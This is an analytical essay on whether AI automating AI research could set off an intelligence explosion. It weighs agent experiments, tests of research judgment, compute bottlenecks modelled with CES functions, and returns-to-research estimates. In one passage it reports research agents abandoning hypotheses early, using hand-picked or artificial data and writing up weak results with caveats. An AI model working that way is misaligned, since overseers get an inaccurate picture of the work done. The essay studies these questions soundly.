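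The most important question for recursive self-improvement is whether the discoveries work on the models that companies build. The best method carried over fairly well to new datasets, recovering 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their own implementation was at fault, and one failed attempt with one idea doesn't settle much. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later extended the approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception. They report that the agents' best methods significantly reduced these behaviours, again as measured on public benchmarks.

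Anthropic came closer to testing judgment with records of its researchers' own sessions with Claude, in which they investigated problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025.

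The test favours the model because it uses moments at which the researcher chose badly, and a model with much worse judgment overall could still do better at those. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports a check on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If every moment in a session resembled one set or the other, the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher chose well at fewer than about a third of them. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of improvement, because the models faced the same moments. But the test doesn't show that Claude's judgment equals that of the people it was helping.

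### Whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole process by giving agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, and asking the papers' authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was whether a language model's persona can be broken down into traits that developers could control separately. The other called for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with web access, specialised chips for experiments, and $3,000 to spend on model use.

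The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, for reasons other than engineering. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

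The agents went wrong when those hypotheses proved difficult to test or support. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious hypotheses after weak results and wrote up what was left. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. In the other, the agent tried a handful of warning signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later raised, but the agents added caveats to the papers when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Agents had a similar problem in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems. They often stopped before completing a submission, so the benchmark allowed up to five rounds of work.

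Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The faults were serious enough that strict grading probably doesn't explain the rejections, and a rerun of the tabular question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of them. But the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models have appeared since. The study is good evidence that capable agents of mid-2026 could fail badly at open-ended research while doing the engineering well, but it doesn't show how often they would fail.

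*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) describes a more mixed result from a telecoms company, where agents developed a model for finding relevant support tickets. Their best model clearly beat a comparable one designed by people, but it did worse than the company's best system, which combined several models with extra training data and a second round of ranking. The agents were very good at searching settings within one approach, but people had come up with the idea of combining several approaches.

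In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People therefore still define the tasks, and they often have to help carry them out. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

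OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human help and oversight. Because it would need an ability that isn't part of the intern's definition, OpenAI's success with the intern is only weak evidence that it will meet the 2028 target.

### Newer tests of research judgment

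In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether models can tell which experiments are worth running before anyone knows the outcome. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked on each of seven recent language-processing papers twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. In each attempt, the model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would meet a threshold it had set, and ranked the five. One of the 84 attempts produced no proposals. Separate AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments from the other 83, including the lowest-ranked ones. This design is useful because researchers rarely learn how the ideas they passed over would have turned out.

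Three AI auditors examined the results. Kanke counted 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. Their top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model wrote down first.

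This doesn't quite show that the models lack judgment, since a model with good judgment might write its best idea first. With only seven papers, the test could also have missed a modest benefit from ranking. And because it compares the models only with simple baselines, it doesn't show whether human researchers would have ranked the experiments any better.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The agents worked from a collection of research literature that ended in 2025. An AI judge checked whether proposals and papers agreed on points such as the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The human papers matched one another on only 11 to 14 per cent of these points, after weighting for rarity, and the agents reached about 18 per cent of that level. They often found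 the same problems as the human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

Agreement with human papers is a questionable measure of judgment, because researchers follow fashions and an excellent idea may be one nobody else has had. To address this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, so most were probably not brilliant ideas that people had overlooked. The test also included lighter models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is a bigger limitation because the strongest models might do considerably better.

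These results fit the failures Kirgis and colleagues observed. In both studies, the agents could find a reasonable direction but had trouble turning it into a research plan that would succeed, so saying that AI can't have ideas oversimplifies what is missing.

### Will judgment arrive like other abilities?

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be just another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny, understanding what other people believe or solving linguistic riddles. Critics could once have cited any of these as something that language models would never do. But the list includes only abilities that AI did acquire, so it shows that confident predictions of a permanent gap can be wrong, but not that a prediction about research taste would be. Improvement on the next-step test supports Anthropic's suggestion more directly, as does Kanke's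 finding that about three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the two smaller ones.

In *IdeaTaste*, however, the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. Either judgment doesn't reliably improve as models become more capable, or matching human papers is a poor way to measure it.

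AI may also develop research judgment more slowly than coding skill. Developers can train a model by trial and error when they can check its answers quickly and reliably, as they can by running tests on code. But they may not know whether a research direction was worthwhile until months later, and even then experts often disagree. Anthropic allows that the judgment separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data. Progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models.

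AI reviewers might offer a way round this problem. If they could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents assessed their own drafts with an AI reviewer, which correctly never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. Evidence that a reviewer agrees with experts on both strong and weak papers would make it much more likely that training can supply judgment.

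AI may also be able to do research without much judgment. Anthropic suggests that agents that can easily run many experiments might make up for a lack of taste by trying enough ideas to find what a very good researcher would have guessed. The weak-to-strong agents did something like this. In *IdeaTaste*, by contrast, performance levelled off far below the human level even with groups of agents up to 17 times larger. This is probably because the weak-to-strong agents got feedback by testing every idea against a score, while those in *IdeaTaste* only wrote proposals. Trying many ideas seems able to replace judgment where someone has built a trustworthy test that is easy to run, but building such a test also takes judgment.

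### Progress without AI judgment

Anthropic argues that compounding acceleration would occur even if Claude never acquired good research taste. In its view, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from flashes of insight. People could then focus on setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is less than 10% of the work, while Claude did the rest.

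This is a strong argument for a large speed-up but a weaker one for compounding. If setting directions took a fixed 5 per cent of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 20 times, however good Claude became at everything else. Each new model would bring the speed-up closer to that limit and add less than the one before. To exceed it, AI would have to take over some of the direction-setting or help people do it faster. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste among the reasons why human labour could become a bottleneck in the feedback loop.

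The 5 per cent might also grow, because more experiments produce more results for people to assess. Anthropic's employees already generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Still, a company whose research staff worked only ten times faster would be very different from any today, as long as the experiments could keep up.

How much the agents' lack of judgment matters therefore depends on what frontier AI research mostly consists of. Present agents already have most of the abilities it needs if nearly all of the work is improving results on clear measures, but not if open-ended questions determine the pace. Kirgis and colleagues, whose results count against the agents, say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

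## Whether more research labour helps when compute is limited

Suppose AI systems do acquire research judgment, and a company can run as many copies as it wants. A shortage of chips could still hold its research back, because researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work. A million automated researchers with the same chips as a thousand human ones would have far more ideas to test, but couldn't run any more experiments of the same size. Revenue from better models could pay for more chips, but data centres take time to build, so people who argue for a very fast explosion usually assume that compute stays fixed.

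The extra researchers might still be useful. They could choose experiments more carefully, design smaller ones, or stop failing ones early. How much this helps depends on how far such labour can substitute for compute.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Applied to AI research, it is:

Research output = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

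Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour and w is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, where extra drivers move nothing without extra lorries. The higher σ is, the better each input can make up for a shortage of the other. (At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use K^w × L^(1 − w), known as the Cobb-Douglas function.)

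In a company where compute and labour have equal weights, and the present amount of each is set to 1, research output is also 1. If labour rises to 100 while compute stays the same, the new output depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

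| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 10 | about 20 | about 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | about 25,000 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output above a fixed ceiling. At 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in labour brings output almost to that ceiling.

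The effect of extra labour also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the weight of compute from its share of research spending, which they put at about two-thirds for a frontier company. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only 4.6 times. The same weighting cuts their estimates of the returns to research (how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort) to a third, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, even though compute puts no ceiling on output at this elasticity.

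The case for an explosion depends heavily on this elasticity, but few writers on takeoff give a value for it. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom do not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a mathematical model that explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experimental or training compute prevents an explosion. Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion assumed an elasticity of exactly 1. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote that report, said in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this value was probably a little too high.

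### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their model, if AI can fully replace human researchers but compute is fixed, an elasticity below 1 allows algorithms to improve explosively only if each advance makes further advances so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion unaided. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. An elasticity above 1 makes an explosion possible if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

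Whitfill and Wu's method relies on the change in prices between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of its response shows how easily it can replace one with the other. If the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1 per cent, compute per researcher should rise by σ per cent. They fitted this relationship to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated the elasticity, σ, at 2.58.

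Whitfill and Wu then replaced the compute input with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. They did this because an experiment at close to frontier scale takes more compute as frontier models grow. A company with a hundred times more research compute can't run any more of these experiments if its largest models have also grown a hundredfold. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

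With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research output by about 35 at an elasticity of 2.58 and add nothing at an elasticity of zero.

Both results come from the same spending pattern. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Each unit of compute got cheaper, so the growing share suggests that companies were using compute in place of people. But models grew faster than compute prices fell, so each near-frontier experiment got more expensive, even relative to wages. If the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment, the growing share suggests instead that companies could not easily replace compute with people.

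The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

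This assumption is especially damaging to the estimate based on frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data cannot show how companies trade off experiments against researchers. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only changes in headcount are left to explain, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The figure of −0.10 therefore deserves very little weight.

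The estimate of 2.58 is not secure either. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold and implies a ceiling on output, although a high one of roughly 300 times the present level with equal weights. They also argue that if raw compute were the right measure, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate. That test means little when the research compute figures are a fraction of those for training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

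### Whether experiments have to be large

The two estimates rest on different assumptions about whether research needs experiments near the scale of the largest models. If small experiments reliably predict what works in large models, a company can run enormous numbers of them on its existing chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the gains from algorithmic improvements depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after including published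 estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the network design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which helped more at larger scale.

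An improvement of this kind may look minor in a small test, so researchers with little compute could overlook it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson describes research at the University of Chicago suggesting that, roughly, the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

But the Transformer would have been hard to overlook, because its advantage was already about eightfold in the smaller comparison. Gundlach and colleagues found that this advantage grew with scale in experiments on Transformers of at most 29 million weights, which are tiny by current standards, and used the trend to estimate the advantage in 2023's largest runs. They knew in advance which design had won, and their totals are sensitive to small errors in the trend. Even so, they used small experiments to learn about large models. Their results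 are a reason to test ideas at several sizes, but they don't show that every important test has to be run near the frontier.

Better algorithms might also need ever more training compute to produce gains, in which case a company with fixed compute would eventually stop benefiting from them. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large training runs, but suggest that this may be because companies kept making the runs larger, which gave researchers little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount of compute. AI researchers with fixed compute might look for such algorithms and find them, as some academic groups do today. This is a reasonable reply, but there is little historical evidence of how fast such a search would go at the frontier.

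### Davidson's replies

Epoch AI, a research institute, had made the objection using one study of American factories, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. With equal weights on labour and capital, that would limit any speed-up to five or six times. Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of this kind often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital only doubles, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by many powers of ten. They also tend to measure short-run effects. Given time, companies reorganise around the input that has become plentiful, and Davidson thinks fast AI workers might do this in days or weeks.

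These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7. They don't show what the right figure is, and the warning about extrapolation applies equally to any higher elasticity estimated from past data.

Davidson adds that factory studies measure the effect of extra workers but not of cleverer or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. In the CES function, however, a cleverer researcher counts only as more labour, and when the elasticity is below 1, the ceiling holds no matter how much labour is added. Cleverer researchers would have to get more out of each experiment to exceed it.

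Davidson argues that AI researchers would get more out of limited compute by choosing experiments better, making them smaller and stopping unpromising ones early. All of this seems possible, although Kanke's test gave little sign that present systems choose experiments well. Whitfill and Wu's model also shows that, if the elasticity is below 1, a one-off gain would raise the ceiling on progress but not remove it. This would be true even if AI researchers learned to get the same information from experiments a thousandth of the size, and so could run a thousand times as many. To remove the ceiling, they would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller experiments.

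Davidson's argument about efficient code is stronger. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. The supply of experiments would then grow along with labour, whereas the objection assumes that it stays fixed. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those on models near the frontier. Efficiency gains don't make these more plentiful if the company uses them to train a more capable frontier model, because the experiments then have to use more capable models too.

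Davidson has two replies to this. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments, which the Transformer example supports to some extent. Second, the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

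Gundlach and colleagues weaken this second reply by showing that measured progress can continue without new ideas. They consider a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in compute. The series appears to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, because the design's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale, but shows no gain when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Steady measured progress over the past decade could therefore partly reflect growth in training runs, which would stop if compute were fixed.

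Davidson also thinks the ceilings implied by economic estimates are implausibly low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases these judgments on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

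He says the exact value within his range makes little difference in the early stages. The table only partly supports this claim, since a thousandfold increase in labour gives 10 times the output at one end of the range and 32 times at the other.

He concludes that there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That chance is high enough to take seriously, but it falls far short of Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

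### How to measure the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. A company could randomly assign researchers to different compute budgets and measure how much each group improved its algorithms. If groups with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, a shortage of chips would be much less of a threat to the loop. Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could run this test at frontier scale, because it would take as much compute as a frontier training run.

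Randomising staff as well as compute would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they said that doubling the researchers alone would add little but doubling both would add a great deal, that would suggest a low elasticity. However, managers would be guessing, and the loop involves increases far larger than a doubling.

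None of these methods would fully capture the time that experiments take. Ho and Whitfill point out that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and that researchers must wait for an experiment to finish before they can build on it. This limits how much progress even an unlimited number of researchers could make in a given time.

### Data and inference compute

Data could also become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in training data. If so, cleverer training methods alone might achieve little. AI could help produce some of this data, such as practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error, but better filtering of existing text is probably a one-time gain.

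Automated researchers also run on chips that could be used for experiments, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to run fewer experiments if it wants to run more researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

More inference compute may not produce much more progress either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1 per cent of speed-up costs roughly $2,500 in human contributors' labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. That exact figure means little because it comes from a single run. But the costs covered experiments as well as inference, which suggests that the agents stalled because they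 ran out of improvements they could find, rather than because they lacked chips.

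## Whether each improvement pays for the next

METR's NanoGPT agents stalled when they could find no more improvements. As Thorstad pointed out, good ideas get harder to find in most fields. Self-improvement speeds up only if the research labour that AI supplies grows faster than this difficulty.

### The Jones model

Economists compare the two with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research effort. The model is:

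Improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage rate of progress:

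Growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed staff can improve efficiency at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the same staff progresses at half the rate once efficiency has doubled, so the company has to hire more people to maintain its original rate.

Progress stays steady if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research. (Strictly, the returns count doublings of cumulative effort, but in steady growth the yearly and cumulative totals double together.)

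Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then rises in step with A, so A can replace R in the formula:

Growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research are above 1. If they are exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If they are below 1, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

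For example, suppose that parallel work involves no loss (λ = 1) and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If the returns are 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so the second doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or 0.79 years. If the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so the second takes 1.35 years even with twice as many researchers.

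| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at the start | Work needed, returns of 1.5 | Years taken | Work needed, returns of 0.7 | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| 3rd | 4 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 7.2 | 1.81 |
| 4th | 8 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 19.5 | 2.44 |
| 5th | 16 | 6.3 | 0.40 | 52.5 | 3.28 |

Efficiency rises 32-fold in both cases, but this takes a little over three years in one and almost ten in the other. In both, AI does all the research, and each generation helps to produce a better one. Good's sentence about machines designing better machines is therefore true of both cases, but progress accelerates in only one.

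### Arguments that leave the condition open

Several common arguments about an intelligence explosion fit either column of the table. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ideas also get harder to find in the accelerating case, where each doubling takes 59 per cent more work than the last. The outcome depends on how much harder they get compared with the growth in labour.

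On the other side of the debate, Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects one automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because AI systems work faster and don't stop for nights or weekends. If Patel is right and the experiments can keep up, progress in every case would take a fiftieth of the time. With returns of 0.7, each doubling would still take longer than the last, but the 32-fold gain would arrive in about ten weeks. A loop that fails the condition could therefore still bring a very abrupt change.

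The simple condition also assumes that research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. While people still do part of the work, effort will probably rise by less than that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general condition that multiplies three quantities:

Returns to research × extra research effort per 1% gain in capability × gain in capability per 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency > 1

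The second and third quantities are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Their product is the percentage increase in research effort that comes from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. In the table this is 1 per cent. If it were only 0.5 per cent, the returns to research would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, so an estimate of the returns is not enough to tell whether it would.

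### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists who have studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that a fixed research staff makes slower and slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies that find the same for software and AI algorithms. One is *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The other is the 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

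This only covers the case in which AI doesn't contribute to the research, so it doesn't count against an intelligence explosion. If the returns are 1.5, a fixed staff also slows down, and each doubling takes 59 per cent longer than the last. Eth and Davidson concluded from evidence on past progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill attribute the continuing disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

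A simple way to estimate the returns is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, each doubling of effort comes with one doubling of efficiency, so the returns are 1. Cunningham and colleagues settle on this value. They take the tripling of efficiency from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. For effort, they use estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3.

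Both growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues summarise other estimates of algorithmic progress, by Gundlach and colleagues, as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. A 2026 estimate by Ho, which covers the whole training process, is 10 times a year. If effort tripled each year, these figures would imply returns of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1, a range that includes both columns of the table.

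The figures for effort are also flawed, because the headcounts include people who do no research and there are no public data on how much companies spend running AI researchers. OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding suggests effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this rise, partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. If the extra inference has greatly increased research effort while algorithms have improved at the old pace, the returns are now lower than 1. Dividing the two growth rates is also exact only when progress is steady, so the method would be least reliable once the loop began to accelerate.

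Companies could narrow the range by publishing the training compute of their recent models. In *AI #196*, thezvi writes that OpenAI has since shared how its pretraining perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) has improved over time. This helps, but perplexity also improves when a company trains with more compute, so outsiders need both figures to work out how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

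### The 15 per cent threshold

To turn the general condition into something they could compare with data, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across past models, a 1 per cent increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 0.065 points, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. This is the elasticity of 6.5 in their calibration. (They treat capability as the exponential of the ECI, so 0.065 points counts as a gain of 6.5 per cent.)

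If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by 0.065 points. With returns to research of 1, that increase must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent to keep the rate of progress from falling. The threshold for a whole point is therefore about 15 per cent more research effort (1 ÷ 0.065).

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

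The calculation assumes that algorithms and compute are interchangeable, because the figure of 6.5 comes from data on compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on scale casts doubt on this assumption. If better algorithms help much only when training runs also get larger, a company with fixed training compute would get fewer points from each gain in efficiency, so each point would have to contribute more than 15 per cent.

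The threshold also depends on the estimate of the returns. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, it rises to about 18 per cent. If they become ten times as efficient, it falls to about 7 per cent. But the tenfold estimate fits badly with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency would by itself add 15 ECI points a year. Opus 4.8 scores only 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than a year earlier, and some of that gain presumably came from compute. If the tenfold figure is right, the 6.5 is probably too high, and halving it would bring the threshold back to about 15 per cent.

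### The 9 per cent estimate

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on how much an extra ECI point adds to research effort. Their rough estimate starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. It was unclear then whether AI gave engineers any uplift, meaning an increase in what a person or team produces when using AI, and one influential study had found that it made them slower. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting an uplift of about 4 times in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold rise over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9 per cent a point. A rise of 15 per cent a point would have required an uplift of more than 9 times.

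This estimate is deliberately generous, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported uplifts of only 1.4 to 2 times. Human labour is also only one input to research. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift multiplies total effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.

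| Uplift over the 16 points | Share of research effort it applies to | Gain in effort per point | Times too weak to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2 times | All | 4% | 3.6 |
| 1.4 times | All | 2% | 7.3 |
| 4 times | One third | 3% | 5.3 |
| 2 times | One third | 1.5% | 10.7 |

These figures all suggest that the loop was too weak on average over the period, but they are much weaker evidence of its strength now, because an average can hide a sharp rise. If the whole fourfold uplift had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A forecast depends most on the gain from the next few points, which nobody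 has measured.

They also suggest a way to estimate the gain from spending. This method treats AI labour as the number of AI researchers a company runs, adjusted for their quality. Work from 2023 on the trade-off between training and inference compute implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the gain in total effort. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, that share would have to be half at the high end of the range and all of the spending at the low end.

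The same calculation can be roughly extended to full automation, in which AI replaces every human researcher and takes over the third of the budget that went on their salaries, while experiments take the other two-thirds. Each point would then add 5 to 10 per cent to research effort, so the loop would still fall short. The exact figures deserve little weight because they rest on two studies of older models doing different tasks, but they show how AI could take over all of the research without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

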